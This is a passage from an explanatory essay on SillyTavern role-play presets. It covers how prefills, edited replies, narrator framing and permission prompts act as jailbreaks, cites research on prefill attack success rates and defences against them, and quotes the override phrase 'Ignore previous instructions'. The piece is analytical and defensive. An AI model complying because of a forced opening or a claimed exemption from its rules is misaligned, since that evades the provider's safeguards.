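Reading only the beginning of a request has a similar problem. The classifier behind Aubakirova and colleagues' figures reads only the first 1,000 characters, or roughly 250 tokens of English. Hana's main prompt, one lorebook entry placed before the character, and her persona would take up 150 of those tokens, so the classifier would read only about the first quarter of Jubei's card.

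A moderator who reads whole requests will see the same text repeatedly, because the front-end resends the history each time. One violent paragraph can appear in dozens of later requests until it no longer fits in the context window or the user removes it. If a company counted the requests that contained it, a single scene could look like a long series of violations. It would be more useful to compare each request with the previous one to see what has changed, including which lorebook entries were added or removed.

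That comparison may require records from more than one request. Anthropic is testing message threads, which store the conversation on its side so that a program can send only the new messages. A thread expires five minutes after its last request. If a front-end used this feature, a single request could contain little more than Hana's question, and a reviewer would need the stored thread to understand it.

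Chat history is also an unreliable record of what the model wrote. SillyTavern's *Chatting* describes an edit button on every message, including the character's replies, and Anthropic's API accepts assistant messages that Claude never wrote. If Jubei insults the innkeeper in the history, the user may have written the insult, and only a saved copy of the original reply would show whether the user or the model wrote it.

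## What does a shared preset do, and why can it change a model's answers?

A preset is a JSON file, like the data inside a character card, but it applies to every character. If Hana's user switches from Jubei to a talking train, the front-end loads a new card but keeps the same preset.

Some presets try to improve the writing, some contain text meant to get a model past its restrictions, and many do both.

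### What the file contains

Most of a preset is a list of prompts. In SillyTavern's code, each prompt has fields for its name, text, message role and identifier, and can also have a fixed depth in the chat. Some entries contain no text and only mark where the front-end inserts the card's description or the chat history. A second list records the order of the prompts and which ones are turned on.

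The switches let one file work for users with different preferences. An author might write one prompt for long replies and another for short ones, turn on the short one and let users swap them. Users can also turn off SillyTavern's built-in prompts, such as the main prompt, but can't delete them. Prompt names are labels for the user and aren't sent to the model. A prompt called "Short replies" could contain quite different instructions, and the user has to open it to find out.

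A preset can also determine whether a card's instructions apply. Cards normally replace the user's main prompt and post-history instructions, but each of these prompts has a setting that prevents this. If the preset's author turns that setting on, the preset's version of that prompt stays in place whatever the card contains.

Users can export their prompts without the rest of the preset. This file includes only the prompts they added, not what they wrote in the built-in ones. Someone who receives it may get an author's style instructions without the main prompt the author wrote to go with them. When they import the file, they see a warning, and then its prompts replace any they already have with the same identifiers.

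The rest of a preset is mostly generation settings, such as the size of the context window, the maximum length of a reply and the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely words. Before writing each token, the model gives every possible next token a probability. A temperature of *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and then rescales them to add up to 100%. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, Jubei's next word is 80% likely to be "sit" and 20% likely to be "leave". At 0.5 the probabilities become about 94% and 6%, and at 2 they become about 67% and 33%.

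Other settings make the model less likely to repeat words it has already used, or make particular words more or less likely. SillyTavern's default settings include a list called "Anti-bond", which makes "bond", "bonding", "future" and "connection" less likely, presumably because models wrote too many scenes in which the characters discover a special bond.

A preset's generation settings make a model's answers vary, but they can't be used to tell it that something is allowed. The same preset can therefore lead to a refusal on one try and a complete scene on the next, so a screenshot of one success is weak evidence that the preset works.

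### What the prompts are for

The prompts in a preset have several functions. In Hana's chat, they might look like this:

| Function | Example |
|---|---|
| Prose style | Write in the past tense, with short sentences and plenty of dialogue. |
| Pacing | Let a game of Go last for several replies. |
| Control of the user's character | Leave Hana's words and decisions to the user. |
| Memory | End each reply with the time, the place and the score. |
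| Permission | A statement of what violence or romance the story may include |

Only permission prompts could be jailbreaks. The others deal with everyday annoyances of writing with a model, such as when it ends a game in one paragraph or has Hana suddenly confess her love for the innkeeper without asking the user.

Wording also affects how well these ordinary functions work. SillyTavern advises users to tell a model what to do instead of what to avoid, because models follow positive instructions more easily. Many presets tell the model not to decide what the user's character does, but some users have had more success asking it to respect that character's autonomy.

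SillyTavern also suggests casting the model as a narrator who describes events and invents the other characters. Jailbreaks use narrator framing too, but here it lets the model play the many characters a story may need, such as an innkeeper, a samurai and a Go board seller in a story set in a town.

A preset can also permit content for ordinary reasons. For example, a user who wants a sword fight to have consequences may need to tell the model that characters can get hurt. Content instructions can make a model stricter, too. One of SillyTavern's sample prompts describes an audience aged 13 to 17 and calls for age-appropriate replies.

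Harmless prompts can also look like attacks. SillyTavern has a separate memory feature that asks the model to summarize the story, with a default limit of 200 words. In a recent copy of the settings, that request begins with "Ignore previous instructions", a phrase often seen in attacks on language models. Here it is meant to make the model briefly stop playing its character and write the summary. In an older copy, the request told the model to pause the role-play instead. A filter that looked only for the phrase would flag this ordinary request for a summary.

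### The slots once named "jailbreak"

Earlier versions of SillyTavern named some of the slots after their purpose. Their settings had separate fields called "main_prompt", "nsfw_prompt" and "jailbreak_prompt", where NSFW, or "not safe for work", usually means sexual content. When the current version loads an old settings file, it moves the text from each of these fields into the newer list of prompts and deletes the field.

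In the new list, the identifiers are still "nsfw" and "jailbreak", but users see the names "Auxiliary Prompt" and "Post-History Instructions". A search for the word "jailbreak" would therefore find even presets that use that slot only to ask for short replies, or that leave it empty.

SillyTavern has changed the names it shows on screen. The 2023 announcement *SillyTavern 1.8.2 Released!* lists "jailbreak and main prompt overrides" among the new features for cards. An older version of SillyTavern's *Advanced Formatting* has settings named "Allow Jailbreak" and "Prefer Char. Jailbreak". By about September 2024, the interface used the current names, and "Prefer Char. Jailbreak" had become "Prefer Char. Instructions".

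The contents changed too. In one user's older settings file, the NSFW slot allows sexual content. The jailbreak slot contains a claim that the chat is exempt from the model's usual rules, along with a request to stay in character. Such requests are common in ordinary role-play, so even a single prompt can mix a jailbreak with acting advice. More recent default settings leave both slots empty, so any jailbreak there has to come from the user, a preset or a card.

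The new name describes the slot better, since people can put any instruction there, but the slot works as it did before. The program still puts the text in the same place and sends the model only that text, not the slot's name.

### Whose instructions carry weight

A preset can change a model's answers partly because it goes where the provider expects instructions from a business. When a company builds a travel app with a commercial model, for example, the company writes the system prompt and travelers type the messages. The company needs to give the model instructions that travelers can't override, so providers train their models to give some instructions more weight than others.

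A SillyTavern user does both jobs. They supply the system prompt, as the company would, and then type Hana's lines, as a traveler would.

OpenAI ranks instructions in its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, every policy and every instruction has a level of authority, and the model should follow the higher one when they conflict. The levels, from highest to lowest, are:

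| Level | Where it comes from | Can a preset override it? |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI's most basic rules | No |
| System | Other rules set by OpenAI | No |
| Developer | General instructions from the API caller | Yes, since a preset can supply them |
| User | Messages from the person chatting | Yes |
| Guideline | OpenAI's defaults | Yes |

OpenAI reserves the system level for its own rules. An API caller's general instructions count as a developer's, even if the front-end sends them in a message with the system role.

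Two of OpenAI's examples show how the ranking works. The model should generally roast a user who asks for it, because the policy against abuse is only a default. If a user asks for help making a bomb, the hard rule overrides the request. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to obey developers and users unless an instruction falls into a category that calls for refusal or a safer, partial answer.

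*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, summarizes an earlier version of the spec, which also ranked instructions within a level. Explicit instructions took priority over implied ones, and later instructions took priority over earlier ones. This fits the experience of SillyTavern's developers, who find that post-history instructions usually override the main prompt.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, similarly ranks Anthropic first, then operators, who build on Claude through the API, and then users. Anthropic compares an operator to a fairly trusted employer and a user to a fairly trusted adult member of the public. One person can be both operator and user, so the constitution also covers hobbyists.

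However, Anthropic wants Claude to look harder at operator instructions that loosen its behavior than at those that tighten it, and to give operators less benefit of the doubt as the possible harm grows. Claude should accept a preset's request for shorter replies without question, but it should scrutinize a claim that anything is allowed.

OpenAI and Anthropic differ on sexual fiction about adults. The version of OpenAI's Model Spec that thezvi summarized treated erotica as sensitive content that the model could write in appropriate contexts. Anthropic's usage policy, in the version that took effect in September 2025, prohibits explicit sexual content, including erotic chats. OpenAI could therefore allow a love scene between the innkeeper Sato and his wife that Anthropic would prohibit. Both that version of the Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution rule out sexual content involving minors.

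A preset can change defaults such as tone, length and how bloody a sword fight is because developers have the authority to change them. That authority doesn't extend to hard rules, so if a preset gets an answer that breaks one, the model has failed to follow the ranking of instructions by authority.

The effect of the role label is also hard to isolate. Role-players told 404 Media that they had moved from ChatGPT to the API. This gave them control of the system prompt, but it also removed OpenAI's own instructions, and either change could have made the model more likely to comply.

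More direct tests suggest that the label is weaker than providers intend. *Control Illusion* (Geng et al., 2025) tested six models with conflicting instructions, including simple ones about formatting, and found that putting an instruction in the system prompt didn't reliably make the models follow it over the conflicting one. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models judge who wrote a text, and so how much authority it has, partly by its style. A preset may therefore influence a model even when the front-end sends it with the user role, as SillyTavern does for post-history instructions on some APIs.

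### When fiction changes the request

A fictional setting can also change what the user is asking for, even when the words are nearly identical. If somebody asks for a letter threatening to burn down an inn, the model has reason to hesitate, because they might send it. If Jubei shouts the same threat at Sato in the story, the user is asking for a scene in which a character makes a threat, and it isn't aimed at a real innkeeper.

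In that case the model hasn't broken any rule by answering. The preset or card supplied the context it needed to interpret the request correctly.

The fictional setting is also too common to be a sign of a jailbreak. SillyTavern's default main prompt describes the conversation as a fictional chat, so every user who keeps the default sends this description with every message. SillyTavern provides instructions for removing it, for users who want to talk to an assistant instead of a character.

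Anthropic's honesty rules allow role-play. Claude isn't supposed to lie, but what it writes in a role-play set up by a user doesn't count as a sincere claim, so it can say in character that it is 61 and has a bad knee. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic also asks it to resist role-play used to wear down its values.

Some content is just as harmful inside a story. Working instructions for a bomb, for example, are still useful to a bomber when a samurai character recites them. The ban on sexual content involving minors also applies to fiction. According to thezvi, the earlier Model Spec extended that ban to transformations of text the user had supplied, such as translations or rewrites, but allowed the model to transform erotica or gore.

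Many requests fall between the threat and the bomb. A novel about a poisoner needs a victim and a motive, but it doesn't need a dose that would work, so a model can write a good scene without the dose. A user who wanted a story may not notice the omission, but one who wanted the dose will consider it a refusal and complain that the model has become censored.

So the fictional explanation works best when the user wants the story itself, and badly when the valuable part of the answer would be the same without the characters.

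### When kinds of training compete

Some jailbreaks have produced answers that no story could justify. In *Jailbroken* (2023), Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt proposed a reason, which they called competing objectives.

A chat model learns to continue text, follow instructions and refuse certain requests. These behaviors are usually compatible. But a prompt can create a situation where refusing would mean disobeying an instruction or dropping a character, and training may not have established which takes priority. The model then sometimes complies with a request it would otherwise refuse.

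A long role-play seems likely to create this kind of conflict. Jubei's card, his example dialogue and a hundred earlier messages set in medieval Japan all make another line from Jubei the natural continuation. A refusal would have to be in a new voice, perhaps that of a polite assistant who hasn't appeared in the story.

Models' imitation of the style of earlier messages may be a milder form of this, but it doesn't prove that the same tendency can make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

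Wei and colleagues described a second weakness, mismatched generalization, in which a model can understand many kinds of input that its safety training never covered. A model that learned to refuse mostly from short, direct requests might miss the same request when it is spread across a lorebook, a character's backstory and twenty pages of dialogue. This is plausible for role-play, but their experiments didn't test SillyTavern chats.

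"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" tested models such as GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, which are now very old, so its results are weak evidence of how often these methods work today. Its underlying argument is still more relevant, because it expected that making models larger wouldn't solve the problem by itself. A company that trains a model toward several goals has to teach it what to do when they conflict. The rankings OpenAI and Anthropic have published are partly an attempt to do that.

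Later research also supports the idea that acting conflicts with refusing. Weixiang Zhao and colleagues, in *Beware of Your Po!* (2025), trained models to play dozens of characters and found that the training made the models less safe, by an amount that depended on the character. This variation suggests that practice at staying in character affects refusals.

However, other researchers have found that even training on harmless material can weaken a model's refusals, so the acting may be only part of the cause. A preset doesn't retrain the model, so it can only bring out conflicts that training left unresolved. A provider can resolve some of them in the model's next version.

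### Steering or jailbreaking

Steering, unlike jailbreaking, changes a model's answers within the limits its provider has set. The same preset can steer or jailbreak, depending on the model and the scene.

Suppose a preset claims that the usual rules don't apply, and the model then writes a sword fight in which a character named Jubei loses two fingers. The user may credit the preset, but the model might have written the scene anyway, because plenty of novels contain worse violence. To find out, the user would have to remove the claim, leave everything else unchanged and run the scene several times. If Jubei keeps losing his fingers, the model didn't need the claim to write the injury.

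When the model refuses a scene without the claim, a prompt that includes the claim is a jailbreak if the provider forbids the scene. But models sometimes refuse scenes that their providers allow, and a prompt that corrects that mistake is steering.

Getting an answer from the model doesn't show that the request was allowed, either. A usage policy sets out what customers may ask for, but training affects what the model will write, and the two don't always match. Even if Claude writes Sato's love scene without any special wording, the account holder may still have broken Anthropic's policy.

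A preset is hard to judge from its text. An author may have written a paragraph in 2023 to jailbreak a strict model, and users may still be sending it to a model that would answer without it. The paragraph then bypasses nothing, but users still pay for its tokens with every message.

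## What happens when the user writes the start of the model's reply?

A preset can also contain the opening words of the model's reply, called a prefill. The front-end puts the prefill at the end of the request with the assistant role, and the model continues as if it had already written those words.

Programmers have long used prefills for routine purposes. Suppose a programmer wants a model to return Hana's name, age and Go rank as JSON. The model may begin with "Here are Hana's details:", which causes an error in a program that can read only JSON. Prefilling an opening brace makes this unlikely, because the most natural continuation is the first field name.

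Role-players also use prefills to start a scene. If the prefill is "Jubei picks up a black stone and", the model has to finish Jubei's sentence, so it can't begin with a comment to the user or a speech by Hana. SillyTavern has a text field for this called "Assistant Prefill" in its Claude settings, and a similar one called "Start Reply With" in its formatting settings.

The field accepts any text, so the user can also write an opening in which the model seems to have agreed to a request it would normally refuse. Such a prefill is a jailbreak, even though the request itself is unchanged.

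### Why the first words matter

The probability that a model gives to each possible next token depends on the request and on everything already in the reply. If *x* is the request and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are the tokens of the reply, the probability of a whole reply is the product of these steps:

P(*y*₁ … *y*ₙ | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₙ₋₁)

A prefill of *k* tokens replaces the first *k* steps with the user's text. The first token that the model chooses for itself is number *k* + 1, and its probabilities are

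P(*y*ₖ₊₁ | *x*, *ŷ*₁ … *ŷ*ₖ),

where the hats mark the tokens that the user supplied.

The missing steps matter because most refusals begin there. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) explain in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* that safety training often teaches a model to give refusal words a high probability immediately after a harmful request. A refusal is less likely after an opening that agrees to help.

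An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model refuses a certain request in its opening words 95% of the time. In the other 5% of cases it starts to answer, but it stops and refuses in 20% of those. Without a prefill, it complies in 0.05 × 0.80 = 4% of cases. A prefill supplies the opening words, so only the later refusals remain and the model complies in 80% of cases.

This calculation assumes that the later refusal rate is 20% in both cases, which may be wrong. When the model starts to answer by itself, something in the request or the earlier text may have made it more likely to comply. When the user forces the opening, the model may be more likely to refuse later. If it did so 60% of the time, compliance would be 40%. A long prefill could instead lower the later refusal rate below 20%.

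Retrying can partly replace a prefill. If each attempt has an independent 4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 18% in five attempts and about 99% in 115. A fair test therefore has to allow the same number of attempts with and without a prefill.

### Tests on open-weight models

Struppek and colleagues at the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran such a test on 50 open-weight models from six developers. They used 179 clearly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each request, they compared 115 attempts with a prefill (five versions each of 23 kinds) with 115 attempts without one. Two other models judged the answers without seeing the prefills. In the main results, an attack counted as a success only if both judges found the answer sufficiently harmful.

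Every model Struppek and colleagues tested was vulnerable. They looked most closely at six large, recent ones. The most effective single kind of prefill succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% for four of the others. When a request counted as a success if any of the 115 attempts worked, the success rate was close to 100% for nearly all of them. The most resistant model, Qwen3-Next Thinking, still gave a harmful answer to 75% of requests.

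Some models answered many of the requests even without a prefill. DeepSeek-R1 answered 83% of them at least once in 115 attempts, so much of its high score with prefills reflects weak refusals in general.

The wording of the prefill also made a large difference. A generic promise to help succeeded on only 19.6% of requests on average across the six models, even with five versions to try, while the most effective kind of prefill succeeded on 73.7%. Many models refused even after a bare "yes", which conflicts with the simplest version of the toy example, where only getting past the opening matters.

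Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family, and in the Qwen3-2507 Thinking family they were easier to attack.

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer. When that thinking began with a prefill, several of these models wrote detailed harmful instructions there and then refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successful attacks because the harmful text was usually well organized, often as step-by-step instructions or runnable code. The larger of OpenAI's two open-weight GPT-OSS models resisted these attacks better, giving harmful answers to 25% of requests. When the researchers made both GPT-OSS models skip the thinking, each gave harmful answers to at least 99% of requests.

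Skipping the thinking also made the larger GPT-OSS model worse at other tasks. With almost all kinds of prefill, its score on a set of mathematics problems fell by 10 to 54 percentage points from 96.2%. This loss is serious for mathematics, but it probably matters less for the many harmful requests that need facts more than reasoning.

These results apply to role-play only indirectly. The test used single requests about weapons rather than a romantic scene a hundred messages into a conversation, and the researchers did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. The attackers also had full control of the model, whereas a company that runs a model for its customers can add a safety classifier or reject the prefill.

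### Training a model to turn back

One possible defence is to train the model to ignore an opening that someone else has written for its reply. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, June 2026) tests several versions of this defence on two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27B.

The version that worked uses two runs. In the first, the original model receives a harmful request with no prefill, and the researchers record the probabilities it gives to possible first tokens. In the second, the model in training receives the same request with a prefill. Training pushes its predictions throughout the prefill toward the recorded ones, so that a refusal stays as likely after the prefill as before it. The researchers also include some ordinary examples of refusals, so that the two runs don't come to match by both complying.

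The effect of a prefill is the compliance rate with it minus the rate without it. In the toy example, this would be 80% − 4% = 76 percentage points. On 50 pairs of requests and prefills not used in training, the difference fell from 52 points to zero for Llama after training, and from 36 to zero for Gemma.

A model that complied with half of all harmful requests, with or without a prefill, would still score zero on this measure. The test also has only fifty cases, so an attack that worked 5% of the time would have about an 8% chance of failing on all of them.

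The cost in general ability was small. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 59.4% to 58.6%.

Other versions, which tried to match the model's internal states instead of its predictions, mostly failed. One of them raised Gemma's figure from 36 to 80 points. Gautam and colleagues attribute the failures to the fact that a language model processes text from left to right. Its internal states for the request are therefore the same whether or not a prefill follows, so matching them teaches the model nothing about the prefill.

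Training against ordinary jailbreaks also gave some protection against prefilling. In a separate comparison on Gemma, with a different set of requests, it reduced the prefill figure from 52 points to 34. This suggests that the two kinds of attack exploit a shared weakness, but that training against one is a poor substitute for training against the other.

### Restoring a refusal as it fades

A second defence corrects the model while it runs, without changing its weights. Yang, Zhao and Li (*J-Anchor*, November 2026) first tracked two signals inside a model as it read a prefill. One corresponds to words such as "harmful" and "illegal", and the other to refusal words such as "sorry" and "cannot". They measured each signal in standard deviations above its average for harmless requests.

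For 572 attacks on Llama-3.1-8B with a short prefill, the average scores at one layer of the model were:

| Moment | Refusal, attack succeeded | Refusal, attack failed | Harm, attack succeeded | Harm, attack failed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Start of prefill | 1.57 | 2.16 | 1.55 | 1.56 |
| End of prefill | 0.72 | 1.66 | 1.30 | 1.57 |
| During the reply | 0.23 | 1.58 | 1.15 | 1.80 |

In the successful attacks, the refusal signal nearly disappeared while the harm signal remained fairly strong. The model could keep producing harmful text even though its internal state still marked the request as harmful. But the refusal signal was already weaker at the start of the attacks that later succeeded, so its fading may only partly explain why they worked.

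J-Anchor, the defence that Yang and colleagues built on this finding, reads both signals just before the reply begins, before the prefill can affect them, and uses them to set a target for the refusal signal. If the signal drops below the target during the prefill, J-Anchor adds some of it back, and it can do so again while the model writes. A gate prevents it from intervening if neither signal was high enough at the start.

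Yang and colleagues tested it on four small models, with a short prefill and with one of 500 tokens. The ranges below cover three sets of harmful requests:

| Model | Short prefill, no defence | Short prefill, J-Anchor | Long prefill, no defence | Long prefill, J-Anchor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54–65% | 0–4% | 88–90% | 0–3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 81–89% | 0–1% | 91–94% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64–79% | 0–0.3% | 83–92% | 0–1% |
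| Qwen3-8B | 68–82% | 0–5% | 82–91% | 1–12% |

Long prefills are harder to defend against. An older method, which trains models to recover from a harmful opening, did about as well as J-Anchor on Llama with short prefills, but it let through 56% to 66% of attacks with long ones.

Refusals of harmless requests rose somewhat. On a set of safe questions that sound alarming, Qwen3.5-4B's refusal rate rose from 11.7% to 17.0%, and Llama's from 22.0% to 23.3%. A sentence like Hana's plan to kill a group of stones could trigger such a refusal. Scores on two sets of mathematics problems rose or fell by no more than three points, but without the gate, Qwen3.5-4B's score on the harder set fell from 87% to 43%.

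The gate is also the weak point. In 100 conversations that moved toward a harmful request over several turns and ended with a long prefill, it switched on in 84, and only one of those produced a harmful reply. It never switched on in the other 16, and 13 of those produced harmful replies. The gate might also miss a long role-play in which no single message looks dangerous, though Yang and colleagues did not test one.

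Both defences depend on whoever runs the model. Someone running it at home can download a version without the extra training or leave J-Anchor out. A company that offers a model through an API can apply either defence, but it can also simply refuse prefills.

### Prefilled replies and edited replies

*Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, November 2025) noted that Anthropic's API supported prefilled replies and OpenAI's did not. Struppek and colleagues add that several providers' APIs support them, and anyone who runs an open-weight model at home can always prefill its replies.

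The same researchers distinguish a prefilled reply from a prefilled turn, which is an earlier assistant message that the model didn't write. A SillyTavern user creates a prefilled turn by editing one of Jubei's earlier messages. The edit changes the conversation that the model reads, but the model still generates the first word of its next reply, where most refusals begin. Li and colleagues therefore treat prefilled turns as the weaker method.

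In four tasks, the researchers used the system prompt to give GPT-4.1 a hidden goal, such as booking only American Airlines flights even when they cost far more, and told it to keep that goal confidential. They then inserted a message in which the model seemed to admit having a secret goal, and asked what it was, but recovered none of the details.

This result comes from one model and one fake admission, so it is weak evidence about role-plays in which the user has rewritten dozens of replies. SillyTavern's developers find that models imitate the earlier messages in a chat, and a long edited history gives a model much more to imitate. Still, a provider that blocks prefilled replies but accepts edited ones removes the more direct method.

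### How Anthropic removed prefill

Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) state in their 5 February entry that the new Claude Opus 4.6 does not support prefilling assistant messages. They give no reason.

Accounts differ on whether Claude Sonnet 4.6, released twelve days later, also dropped support for prefill. Its entry in the release notes doesn't mention prefill, which may explain the confusion. But *Model Migration Guide*, apparently a copy of the reference material that Anthropic publishes for coding assistants, states that a prefill causes an error on both models. A user's post on a Google developer forum, *Bug*, reports that error on both. The restriction remains in later models, and Anthropic's *migration guide* for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the same error on that model and on Fable 5.

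Another forum post, *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, quotes the message the API returns: "The conversation must end with a user message." The API still accepts earlier assistant messages, including ones a user has edited.

Older models kept prefill because the restriction applied only to new ones. Anthropic has since retired several of those older models, including Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February and Opus 4.1 in August. It has also removed other controls that presets use. From Opus 4.7 on, for example, a request that changes the temperature from its default can cause an error.

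Safety is a plausible motive for removing prefill, because prefills work well as jailbreaks. Convenience is another, because it isn't obvious where prefilled text should go when a model thinks before it answers. In the toy example, removing prefill would cut compliance from 80% back to 4%, but those numbers are invented. The real effect on jailbreaks of Claude could be much smaller if Claude already recovered well from forced openings.

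### What else stopped working

Programs that started the reply with an opening brace to get JSON also broke. The usual replacement is structured outputs, a feature that makes the reply follow a format the programmer defines. It came out of beta on 29 January, a week before Opus 4.6 appeared. Structured outputs are better than a prefill for this purpose because an opening brace guarantees only the first character, and the model could still leave out a field or add a comment at the end.

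Anthropic recommends putting instructions in the system prompt instead of using a prefill, but this gives writers less control. A user can ask for a reply that begins with Jubei picking up a stone, and the model will probably write one, but a prefill guaranteed that opening. Continuing a reply that stopped halfway is also more awkward. The front-end used to send the unfinished text back as a prefill, and now it has to add a user message that asks for the rest. The model may then repeat a sentence or change the tone.

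Some software broke even though its developers never meant to use a prefill. An API treats any request that ends with an assistant message as a prefill, and a program can produce such a request by accident. The *Bug* post describes a coding tool that ran normally for several turns, then failed after using 130 credits. The user suspected that the tool had put an assistant message last. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) describes a fix in a toolkit for building AI agents. If the conversation ends with an assistant message and the model doesn't support prefill, the toolkit adds a user message after it.

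The same problem occurs if a SillyTavern preset from 2025 contains a prefill and the front-end sends that prefill unchanged to Opus 4.6. The user gets an error, even if the prefill is only a line about Jubei picking up a stone.

Outside safety researchers, too, can no longer use prefills to examine the newer Claude models through the ordinary API. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers used prefills to recover hints of a model's hidden goals and to make DeepSeek-R1 discuss political topics that its training had taught it to avoid.

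### Preserved thinking

In September 2026, Anthropic began to restrict changes to the earlier conversation as well. The rule concerns thinking blocks, which record Claude's reasoning before it answers. The API returns these blocks encrypted, and a program can send them back with the next request so that Claude can build on its earlier reasoning.

Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now checks whether the text before each returned thinking block has changed since Claude produced that block. That text includes the system prompt, tool descriptions and all earlier messages. If any of it has changed, the request fails, unless the developer has chosen to have the API drop the affected blocks and let Claude answer without them.

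Anthropic's stated purpose is to prevent unauthorized distillation, the training of another model on Claude's output. A user who changed the messages before a thinking block could make Claude write out the encrypted reasoning in readable form. Anthropic says some groups distill Claude on an industrial scale with thousands of fake accounts, and the resulting models can gain its abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic doesn't mention role-play.

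The rule applies to these models and accounts:

| Model | Accounts created from 31 August 2026 | Older accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Yes | No |

It also covers access through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic started with new accounts because it sees the most distillation there.

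### What the rule may mean for front-ends

Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* advises developers to keep a conversation append-only, adding to the end without changing what came before. SillyTavern, by contrast, builds the request from scratch for every reply.

Post-history instructions, for example, come right after Hana's first message in her first request, and Claude thinks and replies. In her second request, the front-end moves them to after her second message. This changes the text before Claude's first thinking block, even though the user hasn't edited anything. If the front-end sends that block back to a model that enforces the rule, the request will fail.

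Many other features would cause the same mismatch. A note at a fixed depth moves forward with each message. A lorebook entry about the innkeeper appears near the top and later disappears. A placeholder inserts different weather, or the front-end removes the oldest messages to save space. If the user edits one of Jubei's replies, every thinking block after that reply no longer matches.

This is an inference from how the rule and the front-end work, not evidence that role-players are seeing these errors. The API checks only the thinking blocks that a program sends back, so it has nothing to compare if a front-end keeps the visible text of old replies and leaves out the thinking. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the technical documentation that shares its title with the help page, tells developers who delete private information from a chat to remove the thinking blocks that come after it as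 well. Claude then works without its earlier reasoning, which probably matters less for a role-played conversation in a pub than for a long programming task.

Users can avoid some thinking blocks by turning thinking off, but only on certain models. Thinking is always on in Opus 5.5. According to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking*, users can turn it off in Haiku 5.5 unless they have chosen one of the two highest effort levels, and Sonnet 5.5 has a setting that stops it from thinking before it responds.

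A front-end would need some redesign to keep the reasoning. Anthropic is testing system messages that apply to a single turn and then stay in the history without using tokens. These would suit post-history instructions, since the front-end could leave old instructions in place. New background could go at the end of the chat instead of the top. For long stories, Anthropic offers its own way to summarize older messages, which can keep the reasoning in recent ones valid.

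Users can still rewrite the story. Once the thinking blocks are removed, Claude reads an edited chat as it did before. The rule may make role-play less convenient or slightly less coherent on new models, but it does little to prevent jailbreaks that depend on edited text.

People who change accounts could be affected more. On Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, only the account that produced a thinking block, or one linked to it, can use that block. If someone continues a chat with another person's key, or with a new account after a ban, the API silently drops the old thinking. The story carries over because the front-end stores it as ordinary text.

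The check may not apply to users who reach Claude through an aggregator. In one version of its page on Fable 5.1, OpenRouter says that requests sent through its service are exempt. In another, it makes the exemption conditional, so role-players can't assume that it holds.

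## How do communities share, test and update their presets?

When a new model rejects prefills, someone has to remove the prefill from each preset that contains one and share the corrected file. Hobbyists do this work, mostly for free, in forums and chat groups.

*Character Flaws* (López G., Siegel and McAweeney, 2025) is the most detailed public account of these groups. Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, published it in March 2025. The analysts were looking for harmful characters, so people who share presets for harmless purposes, such as getting better Go lessons, hardly appear in it.

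The analysts searched five popular sites (Character.AI, SpicyChat, Chub AI, CrushOn.AI and JanitorAI) for harmful characters that were active on 31 January 2025. They also collected posts from August 2024 to late January 2025 on eight Reddit forums, one of them about SillyTavern. They took the 20,000 posts with the most engagement from each forum and used software to group posts with similar meanings. They also read archived threads from 4chan, a mostly anonymous message board, and messages from public servers on Discord, a chat service.

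Some Reddit posts dealt with getting past filters and improving jailbreaks, and others recommended sites with fewer restrictions. People also swapped advice on building characters, helped each other with technical problems and complained. The analysts chose the posts with the most engagement, so their sample was more likely to include a heated argument than a short post announcing a preset update.

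### Where presets and results circulate

Graphika found many jailbreaks inside ready-made presets, which were often named after their authors' aliases. This credits the authors and probably also helps users know whom to ask when a preset stops working.

These communities keep much of their knowledge on paste sites, where anyone can publish a page of text without running a website. They also use blogs and anonymous shared documents. Such pages matter most to people on 4chan, where some boards delete threads after people stop replying, because newcomers can still read a page after the thread that announced it is gone.

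People also share chat logs, which are saved transcripts of conversations with a character. They post some logs to show others how to use the character and some as trophies, and some people read logs as erotic fiction. Authors can turn a log into lorebook entries or use it to design another character. At least one website automatically collects pictures of the logs that people post on 4chan.

Logs are also the closest thing these communities have to published test results. They are poor evidence because the person posting a log chooses which conversation to show and may have edited the character's replies.

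4chan users maintain a public ranking of commercial and open models by how well each handles role-play, including erotic role-play, and update it as new models appear. A user whose preset no longer works on one model can use the ranking to find another.

Some of the more skilled authors take requests for characters through online forms, or publish lorebooks that set a style of narration and ask others to test them. Others hold polls and write the character that wins. On 4chan, people submit character cards to weekly themed competitions.

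Graphika dates these competitions to 2021, which seems too early for character cards. Character.AI opened its public beta in September 2022, and SillyTavern began in February 2023. People on 4chan were already discussing AI text adventures in 2021, so Graphika may have combined an older contest with the newer ones. It also describes themes from 2024, so the existence of the competitions is not in doubt.

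### A few authors and many users

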